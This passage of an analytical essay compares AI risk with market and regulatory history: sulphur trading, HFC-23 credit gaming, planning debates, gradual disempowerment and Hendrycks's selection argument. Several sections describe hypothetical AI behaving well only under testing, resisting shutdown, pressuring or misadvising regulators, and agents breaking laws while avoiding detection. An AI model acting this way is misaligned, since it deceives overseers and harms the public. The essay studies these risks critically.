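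The largest benefit, to human health, was unplanned. Fine sulphate particles proved much more dangerous to people than anyone had known, while lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists expected. Schmalensee and Stavins estimated the health benefits at roughly $50 billion to more than $100 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

This discovery justified a tighter cap, but the law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) change the cap. In 2005 the agency tried to tighten it through a separate rule. A court struck that rule down in 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in one day. Limits on individual states later replaced most trading between them, and by 2012 an allowance cost 56 cents. Emissions stayed low, but the market that had helped reduce them had almost disappeared.

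### Paying factories to destroy waste

The sulphur programme charged firms for pollution. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, governments and companies in rich countries could instead pay for reductions in developing countries. They bought credits from projects there and counted them towards their own targets. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

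The rules treated a ton of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide (Öko-Institut, 2005). A plant that produced 3 kilograms of this waste gas per 100 kilograms of refrigerant could therefore earn credits for 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each kilogram of refrigerant it made. In comments to the United Nations, the German research institute Öko-Institut described a case in which these credits would be worth about $4.50, more than twice the cost of making the refrigerant.

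The United Nations had foreseen that plants might make extra gas in order to destroy it. It limited both the ratio of waste to refrigerant and the amount of refrigerant that could earn credits, using each plant's past records. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined how 19 projects had responded:

- Eleven plants kept their waste ratio at or just above the highest level that earned credits, although ratios had varied much more before the scheme.
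- Two plants went through periods in which they could earn no credits because they had already reached the yearly limit. Both made much less waste in those periods, and one plant's ratio fell to 1.1%.
- One plant made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached the yearly limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the new crediting year.

Two plants are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain why eleven others settled just above the limit. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also concluded from project data that some of the claimed reductions may not have been real. By then buyers had spent several billion dollars on about 260 million of these credits, according to PR Newswire's *CDM Methodology for HFC-23 Credits Should be Retired*.

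NRDC's *The Curious Case of HFC-23* points out that false credits can make total emissions rise, because each credit lets its buyer emit another ton. Plants partly offset this by destroying some gas above the limit without earning credits. The scheme as a whole may therefore have made little difference to emissions, which is a poor return on several billion dollars.

Sulphur dioxide regulators only had to measure chimney emissions. Officials awarding credits for HFC-23 had to estimate how much gas a plant would have made without the scheme, and the plant's managers had an incentive to keep that estimate high. Hanoi's payment for rat tails had a similar flaw. The HFC-23 problem came to light because two plants happened to have periods when their waste gas earned no credits. AI developers who worry that a model behaves well only during tests would like a similar chance to see how it behaves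 when nothing depends on the result.

### The planning debate

Some socialists wanted to replace the market instead of correcting it. In 1922 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could not allocate resources sensibly without market prices. Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. Hayek's 1945 argument about scattered knowledge implied that finding the right prices this way was impossible in practice. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that computers had made the task easy. Parson (2020) observes in *Max* that evidence could not settle this dispute, because both sides relied on guesses about future technology.

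The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had meanwhile invented a method for calculating the best plan, now called linear programming. Suppose a workshop has 120 kilograms of wool and 120 hours of labour. A coat takes 1 kilogram and 2 hours, and a blanket takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour. If the planner values a coat at 4 and a blanket at 5, the best plan is 40 of each, with a total value of 360. The method also yields a "shadow price" for each resource, which is the amount one more unit would add to the total value. Here it is 2 for a kilogram of wool and 1 for an hour of labour. In principle, planners could announce these prices and let each workshop make its own decisions.

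Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how long this calculation would take for a whole country. With the fastest methods he knew of, the time within which a computer is guaranteed to finish grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to choose, so planning for a thousand times as many quantities takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan for 12 million quantities in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 places, one plan would take about a thousand years. Lange's approach would be no faster, because calculating the best prices is as hard as calculating the best plan.

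This estimate dates from 2012 and assumes that an economy is as hard to plan as the worst problem of its size. Faster computers and better methods will reduce it, and in a reply to critics, Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, describes the difficulty as one of scale, not principle. But his other objections don't depend on the speed of the computer. Managers lie to planners about what they have and what they can make. Linear programming also assumes that doubling the output of a good takes twice the resources, whereas a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much empty as full. No efficient general method exists for problems with such fixed costs. (Fixed costs cause trouble for markets too, because they lead to monopolies.)

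The most basic objection is that a plan needs an objective. If the planner in the example values coats at 12 instead of 4, the best plan is 60 coats and no blankets. The mathematics doesn't determine what a coat is worth, and nobody has considered preferences about 12 million products in a thousand places. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would make many more choices about whose wants matter when they filled in the details. Firms avoid this problem by pursuing profit, and markets avoid it by giving more weight to people with more money, which Shalizi considers repulsive when wealth is very unequal.

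### What a better planner would change

Parson sets the computing problem aside by imagining Max, an AI planner with unlimited computing power, and compares three jobs it might do. In the first, Max tells every firm what to use and produce. The quantities fit together perfectly, but the firms still have human managers, who know things that Max doesn't. They can lower quality, divert supplies or mistreat workers, and more computing power does not remove their reasons to do so.

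If Max sets prices instead, managers can keep some of the profit from running their firms well. But Max then needs data on every technology and every buyer's tastes, mostly to reproduce the prices that a market would have found anyway. Parson therefore prefers a Max that lets people trade freely and adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction, equal to the harm or benefit to everyone else. This extends the tax of 30 from the first example to the whole economy and updates it continually. Such a system could have charged more for sulphur dioxide emitted upwind of a city, and raised the charge when scientists learned what the particles do to people's lungs. Shalizi likewise accepts that his case against full planning does not apply to intervention in existing markets.

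Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, denies that computing power is the obstacle, which seems to contradict Shalizi only because the two are discussing different calculations. Samothrakis is discussing the equation x = Ax + d, where d lists what consumers should get, A lists what each product requires, and x is the total that industry must make. If each ton of steel takes 0.2 tons of steel to make and consumers should get 100 tons, industry must make 125. A computer can solve this for an enormous number of goods, but only after someone has decided what to produce and by which method. Shalizi thinks those decisions are the hard part.

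Samothrakis agrees that this isn't really planning, because the equation contains only products that already exist. A government that used the 2023 economy as its model would, after much effort, have only a perfected version of that economy in 2030. Factories would also meet their quotas in ways nobody wanted, for example by baking the required number of loaves but skimping on quality.

AI has advanced much since Samothrakis wrote, in 2023, that it was nowhere close to replacing human labour. An AI planner might now invent products as well as count them, which weakens his objection about new products. It would still have to find out whether people wanted them, most likely by offering them for sale. Firms could also use better AI to find the most profitable way around each rule, so whether planning became easier would depend on how far the planner's AI was ahead of theirs. However good its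 AI became, the planner would still have to decide how to weigh one person's wants against another's.

### When firms change the rules

Unlike Muir's hens, which could not influence how he selected them, firms can try to change the rules they compete under, and this may be cheaper than obeying them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

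Even the sulphur programme made concessions to industry. The law encouraged power stations to install devices that remove sulphur from smoke, partly to protect producers of high-sulphur coal, and this may have raised costs. The government also gave allowances away, partly because power companies would have strongly opposed buying them. Giving them away did little damage, because in a well-functioning allowance market the initial allocation has little effect on who ends up polluting. Congress could therefore use free allowances to win support without weakening the cap.

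Organisations that profit from a rule may defend it after it has failed. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, criticised the World Bank for publicly defending the method of awarding HFC-23 credits while the Bank had money invested in the credits (EIA, 2010).

Rules that are easy to correct can also be easier for special interests to weaken. Weitzman noted that an agency able to adjust a price quickly may be more likely to give in to these interests than a legislature that sets quantities. Congress fixed the sulphur cap in law, which made it harder to weaken but also kept the EPA from tightening it.

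Firms can also avoid a tax by moving abroad. Suppose that factories in the first example can move to a country without the tax and ship their product back for 15 per unit. Buyers then pay 35 instead of 50 and buy 65 units, all from abroad. If the harm is the same wherever production takes place, as with greenhouse gases, each unit costs the world 65 (20 to make, 15 to ship and 30 in harm). The total net benefit is 162.5, far below the 800 that the market produced without the tax. Charging the same tax of 30 on imports would bring the factories back, but the government would have to know how foreign factories made each product. Firms may also be able to stop the tax from passing just by threatening to leave.

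AI developers, like other firms, can resist regulation by lobbying or relocating. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, warning that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though it is unclear how much the lobbying influenced him. Moving may also be easier for an AI company than for a power company, because an AI company can serve customers from computers in another country.

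AI systems might also put pressure on their developers, even unintentionally. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers within days after many users protested. The model had qualities that made people campaign for it without any prompting from it. A more capable system with goals of its own could seek such support deliberately, or give slanted advice to the officials who regulate it.

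Firms would still lobby if the regulator were an AI planner. Parson's Max could not accept a bribe or a job in industry, but someone would have to define the social welfare it pursues. A small change to that definition could shift taxes and subsidies throughout the economy, so firms would have more to gain from influencing the definition than from influencing any single agency today.

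## Corporations and economies as superhuman systems that people already live with

A government that regulates a large company is trying to control something more capable than any one person. Boeing can design an airliner, which no single engineer could do. It also pursues profit, which often conflicts with what other people want. Some commentators therefore call corporations misaligned superintelligences.

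People draw opposite conclusions from this comparison. Optimists point out that societies have grown much richer in the age of corporations, with fairly limited side effects, so people can probably live with superhuman AI too. Pessimists answer that people have already failed to control such systems. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. In a 2021 paper on corporate capitalism and AI, Leggett calls corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". Leggett adds that where regulation is weak, the law may even require them to harm people if this benefits shareholders.

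### What a company can do that its members cannot

Both morals depend on how corporations are superhuman. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence would think much faster than people, a quality superintelligence would think better thoughts than people can, and a collective superintelligence would combine many minds. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves the term for something far more powerful than any existing organisation. They excel at work that people can divide into pieces small enough for one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

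Games show the same limit. If a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have picked the strongest player on its staff, but it would not have played much better than that person and so would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each of their moves.

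Extra people help little with a problem that nobody can divide, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a team always uses the best idea that any member suggests. That best idea averages 131 in a team of ten, 150 in a team of 100, 165 in a team of 1,000 and 197 in a team of a million. Going from a thousand people to a million improves the result by less than a fifth. One person working alone would match the typical best idea of the 1,000-person team about once in 1,700 attempts, so the team produces such ideas more reliably, but a single person could still have them.

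Real companies do worse than this, because colleagues tend to think alike and a company can use its best idea only if somebody recognises it. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, helped by a move that a commentator at first took for a mistake. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the managers would probably have rejected it.

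Companies are also slow. They can do a lot of work at once, but they cannot react faster than the people who make their decisions. This is partly why governments, which are slow too, can keep up with them. Advanced AI need not have this limit, because it could think faster than people. It could also run many closely cooperating copies of itself and improve its own design, whereas a company cannot redesign its employees' brains.

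The optimists' conclusion looks weak, since governments have coped with corporations partly because corporations have limitations that advanced AI may not share. The pessimists' conclusion is somewhat stronger. If people struggle to control slow organisations of roughly human intelligence, they may well struggle more with something faster and cleverer. But tobacco companies won because they had money and found people willing to take it, not because they outthought everyone else, so their success is weak evidence of what superior intelligence could do.

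### AI as a social technology

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig (2022) compares AI to human institutions without treating either as a mind. He argues that people invented machines, bureaucracies and markets to process more information than one person can. Markets reduce the world to prices, bureaucracies to entries on forms, and computers to bits, so each misses whatever its input leaves out. Usually, markets attract information with rewards, bureaucracies demand it, and machines gather what people have left behind.

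Danzig concludes that people need not be alarmed if nobody can fully explain an AI system's outputs, because nobody can predict the stock market either, and people would not need markets if they could. Engineers usually test a machine once and then approve it, but an AI system may change and will meet situations that nobody foresaw. Danzig would treat it more like a junior official, with probation, continuing supervision and audits, and then either wider responsibilities or removal.

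Like breeding, this works best while the supervisor understands more than the subject does. Danzig himself points to another difficulty, that societies took centuries to develop their controls on markets and bureaucracies and AI will leave them much less time.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) go further and call it a mistake to think of large models as agents. A price summarises countless facts about production in one number, as Hayek described, and an election result summarises the opinions of millions of voters. A language model summarises an enormous body of human writing and can also rearrange it. All of these summaries lose information. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

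The comparison raises useful questions that talk of superintelligent agents can obscure. Models are most accurate about what is common in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform. The companies that own them profit from cheap access to other people's writing, while the writers want to be paid. A summary can also hide danger. Before 2008, central banks watched a few main economic variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis began. Farrell and colleagues add that people had to work for a long time to establish safeguards such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance.

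However, the comparison no longer describes well what AI systems do. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system might one day be an agent, but thought that such systems were very far off and that enlarging existing models would not produce them. Models now work through long tasks on their own, and in the 2026 break-ins they entered other organisations' computers in pursuit of a goal. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about where the models' knowledge comes from, but a system can summarise human culture and also act on its own, just as corporations process information as markets do and also make plans.

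### Companies need people

The most important difference between a corporation and a hostile AI is that the corporation is made up of people. In one thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including its makers. The directors of a tobacco company may accept the deaths of many customers, but they would refuse a plan that killed everyone, themselves included.

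Employees and directors also have interests that conflict with the company's. An executive may turn down a profitable crime, such as having a rival's chief executive murdered, because shareholders would get much of the benefit while the executive risked prison. Governments exploit this conflict by punishing individuals as well as companies. Every company also operates among other companies, governments and customers, who are about as intelligent as its own staff.

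This restraint comes from the people a company needs to pursue profit, not from the goal itself. A company that replaced its staff and managers with AI could keep the goal and lose much of the restraint.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this point from companies to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

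1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
3. If AI can replace people in these roles, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will also pursue those results more effectively.
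5. A loss of human influence in one system will make further losses likely in the others.
6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

None of these steps requires a sudden jump in ability or an AI that seeks power. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human participation matters more than deliberate steering, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

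In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Most people earn money by working and then spend it on what they want, which gives businesses a reason to provide it. If AI does the work, the money will by default go elsewhere. Firms that insist on close human supervision may lose to firms that don't, since AI systems work without rest and anyone with enough computers can copy them. Workers who expect automation will also have less reason to train, which makes them easier to replace. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that the danger had passed.

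The Fisher market described earlier shows how people could lose out even if they have as much money as before. Suppose people have 100 to spend and buy all ten available plots of land at 10 each. If AI-run businesses then arrive with 900 to spend, the price rises to 100 and people can afford only one plot. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Entertainment and many other goods might become extremely cheap, but that would be little help to people who could no longer afford land, energy or food.

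States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order, but automated police might never refuse. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, as evidence that governments answer less to citizens they need less. This evidence is limited. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of money. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and depends on their work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither.

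Culture is the hardest of the three to measure. Ideas have always needed human minds to carry them, so an idea that destroyed its believers usually disappeared with them. AI systems that write, read and pass on ideas could remove this limit. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. People have since found it easy to make other companies' models behave like Sydney, which is partly why the character spread. The harm was small.

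### How the economy, the state and culture affect one another

When one part of society fails, another may be able to correct it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the government to do this can give it more power over citizens. If people lose their wages, for example, the government can tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state. A government that once needed its citizens' taxes would now pay their living expenses, so it would have power over them and they would have less over it. Similarly, a government could protect people from manipulative AI by controlling what AI systems publish, but it would then have more control over what citizens read.

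Influence also passes from one system to another, whether or not people benefit. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which can bring them friendlier laws and more customers. In a later essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people keep assuming some other system will solve the problem. Economists trust the state to redistribute wealth, while other people trust democratic culture to restrain the state, and few ask what happens if AI weakens all of these at once.

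This reasoning shows that the usual safeguards could fail together, but not how likely this is. A citizen who receives an income from the state can still vote, and if most voters depend on that income, politicians have a strong reason to protect it. The argument holds only if elections also stop constraining politicians, through manipulation, automated policing or dependence on AI advisers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each could happen but do not estimate the chances.

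Kulveit and colleagues first propose measurements, such as tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Governments could also tax AI revenue, require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets. People could have AI delegates to represent their interests. But most limits on AI would sacrifice some of its benefits, so companies would try to get around them, and countries that adopted them might fall behind countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

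### Would the owners of AI keep control?

Several critics doubt that people would lose power without anyone in particular gaining it. Shareholders seldom understand everything their companies do, but they still receive the profits and can decide how to spend them. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners should stay in charge, and they have strong selfish reasons to make sure they do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates this kind of scenario about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

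Defenders answer by imagining two competing companies. One tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The other gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the company's human managers must stay in charge. Defenders expect the first company to win and its managers to lose control of it.

The critics reply that the restriction may put a company at almost no disadvantage. An AI that reliably served its managers could compete just as hard and let them decide what to do with the gains. The disadvantage is larger if making AI reliable takes time. Suppose either company is equally likely to be ahead, with every lead up to three months equally likely, and the first to finish takes everything. If the careful company delays for a month of safety work that has a 50% chance of success, it wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead. The probability of that is one third,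 so its chance of winning and keeping control falls from one half to one sixth. This is a serious loss, but it happens once, and it comes from the familiar difficulty of making AI do what its owners want.

The outcome therefore depends on whether control puts a competitor at a one-time disadvantage or a continuing one. A company that started at the same size as its rival and fell 10% further behind every year would be about a third of the rival's size after ten years. The continuing disadvantage may be small if AI systems can reliably check their successors, but it could be large if people have to examine every generation themselves.

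Even if the critics are right, owners could keep control while everyone else lost it. The owners may not keep it for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Other critics expect AI to strengthen ordinary people. If everyone had an AI that served them faithfully, they could ask it whether a proposed law or contract would leave them powerless. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares an AI that accepts correction to prosthetic legs, and contrasts it with being carried in a sedan chair. Kulveit answers that powerful AI will probably come from a company or a government, so it may not represent its user at all. A person may also prefer not to hear that a convenient arrangement will take away their independence,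 and an AI that respects this preference will not tell them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-designed AI might do better by everyone's standards. This is a fair objection to treating every transfer of decisions as a loss, because people already leave medical and legal decisions largely to experts and usually benefit. But they can still change doctors if they want to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction by defining permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI would not meet that definition as long as people could still change its objectives, rules or authority.

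### Could people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument treats technology as an almost independent force and society as a passive victim, and that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, argued about them and organised against them. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheavals of its own, possibly before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

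Resistance could change the course of events, and Kulveit and colleagues give it too little attention, but its success depends partly on timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a mass protest works better when soldiers may refuse to fire. If AI replaces workers and soldiers, people who wait until they are badly off may have little left to bargain with. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could respond to problems as they emerge, but this too would work only if the problems became obvious while most people still had jobs, votes that mattered or something else that others needed.

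*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants rather than machines alone. It treats relying on a chatbot as harmful only when this distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. These are losses for individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a lasting loss of influence over whole institutions, and a person could suffer one without the other.

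*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* instead questions whether present institutions, the argument's starting point, serve people well enough to correct themselves. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people fairly well, and acknowledge that societies have permitted slavery-like exploitation and genocide. If institutions are already worse than Kulveit and colleagues assume, AI has less to destroy, but people also start with weaker means of defending what they have.

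### Can decent values compete?

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks whether good values could lose to worse ones even if people keep control of their AI systems. He thinks AI will eventually outcompete human labour at almost every job, but this would not by itself make human values uncompetitive. Parents who hire a security guard use the guard's labour to protect the children they love, and AI labour could serve human values in the same way.

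Competition can still leave everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, but neither dares to disarm alone. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because everyone gains from an agreement and better technology may make agreements easier to keep. He worries more about competition in which having worse values is itself an advantage.

Paul Christiano has argued for the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly the claim that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. For example, a person who wants to make people happy might compete with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Both need resources first, so they can gather them in the same way and differ only in how they use them afterwards.

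Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake, which he calls a locust. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let its owner travel to the next one 1% faster, which would save about 10,000 years on a journey of a million years. Someone with a use for the galaxy would hesitate to burn it, and so would the paperclip machine. A locust would burn it without hesitating and could therefore claim new galaxies first, like the wasteful colonists in Hanson's example. No one could make a deal with the locust to avoid the waste, because it doesn't see the waste as a loss.

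More ordinary disadvantages may matter sooner. People who refuse to lie or steal, or who stop to consider whether they are making a mistake, may lose to people who don't. A society that protects fragile human bodies also has a weakness that a society of machines lacks.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that space warfare favours defenders, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Easy defence would stop locusts from taking galaxies that others already hold, but they could still reach unclaimed ones first and defend those just as easily. Another listener pointed out that the assumption could also fail in favour of good values. Carlsmith conceded that he had picked the rival to suit his argument, and that real competition might never produce a locust. He still sees a pull towards locusts, because an agent that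 comes to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that doesn't.

A third listener asked why competition would reduce goodness when markets reward people for giving others what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to wants in proportion to the money people have to spend on them, as the Fisher market does. A market among agents that care only about paperclips would run very efficiently and produce many paperclips.

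It is also uncertain how bad a future of unrestricted competition would be. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, their experiences might have value. Millidge discusses the question in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). According to a commenter on the online version, parts of the talk suggest that competition might favour love, friendship and play even among advanced AI systems. The commenter disagrees, partly because an AI that needs more help can copy itself. This is a strong objection, since people evolved friendship in a world where they could not copy themselves and had to cooperate with others.

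Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least against locusts. Governments might forbid anyone to create such agents, or restrict reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. He also fears these remedies, because they would demand great foresight and constant control, and might end in tyranny or stagnation. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

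A listener told Carlsmith that targeted limits on competition sound like what liberal democracies already impose on capitalism, and he largely agreed. But democracies impose those limits through governments that are accountable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that accountability.

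## Will competition select for dangerous AI systems?

Carlsmith used a hypothetical locust to show how bad values could win a competition. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks that ordinary rivalry between companies and between countries could have a similar effect, even if nobody wants it. The novelist Samuel Butler expressed the general idea in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when he predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

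### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI systems vary, new ones inherit traits from existing ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between states will largely decide which ones spread.
3. Selection of this kind tends to favour selfish traits.
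4. Therefore, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish, which will make them dangerous if they are also more intelligent than people.

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it pursues its own interests with little regard for people. Such an AI might deceive them, gather power or resist being shut down.

In his scenario, nobody sets out to build such a system. Companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and add constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can and more, so it will generally do better. Companies stop checking their agents' work after it has gone well for months or years, and give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some agents become so important to power grids or financial systems that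 nobody can easily turn them off.

A small calculation shows how this selection might work. Suppose a company whose AI always obeys the law earns 100 a year. A rival's AI breaks the law when this looks profitable, which brings in another 10 but carries a 20% chance of a fine of 30. The rival earns 104 on average. If the companies start out equal and the rival grows 4% a year relative to the law-abiding company, it will have 69% of their combined business after 20 years. Doubling the fine reverses the advantage, cutting the rival's average earnings to 98. But if the rival's AI then learns to halve its chance of getting caught, average earnings return to 104. In this example, whether competition favours law-abiding or law-breaking AI depends on how much law-breaking the authorities can detect.

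One careful developer would not be enough to prevent this, because others could build less scrupulous systems and outcompete it. Hendrycks also expects the process to be fast, because selection depends on the number of generations, and a new generation of AI might eventually take minutes rather than the decades a human generation takes.

Evolution sometimes produces altruism towards relatives and towards others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between people and AI systems that outdo them at everything. Such systems would share no genes with people and need few favours from them. Selection between groups can also curb selfishness within a group, as it did when Muir's hens stopped attacking their cage-mates. AI systems selected in teams might likewise learn to cooperate with one another, but this would help people only if people's interests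 counted towards the team's success.

The 2023 paper says that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development". Hendrycks (2024) goes further in lecture slides, calling some misalignment inevitable. This stronger claim is justified only if all three premises are well established, and critics have mostly attacked the third.

### Domesticated or feral?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in 2025 in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But those conditions are a minimum, and some processes that meet them have little in common with evolution in the wild.

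The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that such differences could be described by placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, since small changes on a smooth landscape can lead gradually to better designs. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. A typical population of beetles is close to the textbook case on all three. Empires and computer viruses are marginal cases, because an empire can grow at its neighbours' expense without having offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

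Boudry and Friederich think AI development is probably far from the textbook case too. Beetles vary through small accidents of inheritance, whereas engineers make large changes on purpose and sometimes start from scratch. A beetle inherits only from its parents, but an AI laboratory can borrow ideas from any competitor, so there are no separate lines of descent for selection to work on. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

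None of this makes AI development safe. Foresight affects which variants arise, and engineers may find a harmful but profitable trait much sooner than it would arise through random mutation. Boudry and Friederich's more important point is about who chooses among the variants.

In an article for Human Progress, Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped and regained its autonomy. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam freely. Dogs rarely attack people because breeders seldom breed dogs that do. Pit bulls are aggressive towards other animals because some breeders wanted them to be. Boudry and Friederich group today's AI with dogs. Companies, customers and regulators all prefer obedient, helpful systems, so competition should favour those traits.

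Hendrycks's third premise is ambiguous about what makes a trait "selfish". Genes for fluffy coats have spread among poodles because people like fluffy dogs. Biologists may call such genes "selfish" because they behave as if they were promoting their own spread, but this does not make poodles selfish. If a "selfish" trait is any trait that leads people to copy an AI, the premise is true by definition, but honesty could then count as selfish. If the term instead means a trait that benefits the AI at people's expense, the premise is alarming, but it needs evidence that the people who choose AI systems will reward such traits.

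Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy to argue that even ruthless competition need not produce dangerous results. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become very safe, because passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash, and regulators ground those airlines. The comparison is helpful but limited, because crashes are hard to hide and kill the airline's own customers. Competition gives much weaker protection when the harm is invisible or falls on outsiders, as the harm from sulphur dioxide did.

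Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If superintelligent AI systems went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision, selection would favour those best at surviving and eliminating rivals, which would be gravely dangerous. They set aside a separate argument, instrumental convergence, which does not depend on evolution. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Even a perfectly domesticated AI could therefore be dangerous.

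### What training selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks both arguments start from a mistaken picture of AI. Evolution selects whole organisms. Every ancestor of a living thing survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else about it. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that AI development selects parameters, network designs, training methods and data by how well they help systems perform useful tasks, not by whether an individual system survives.

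It is often unclear what would count as the individual in this kind of selection. A single service may call on dozens of models, each for a few moments, and many copies of a system may share what any one of them learns. Useful designs also pass freely between laboratories, whereas bats could never inherit the wings of birds. Drexler adds that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals of their own, so a system that only reasons about goals when asked has no instrumental reason to protect itself.

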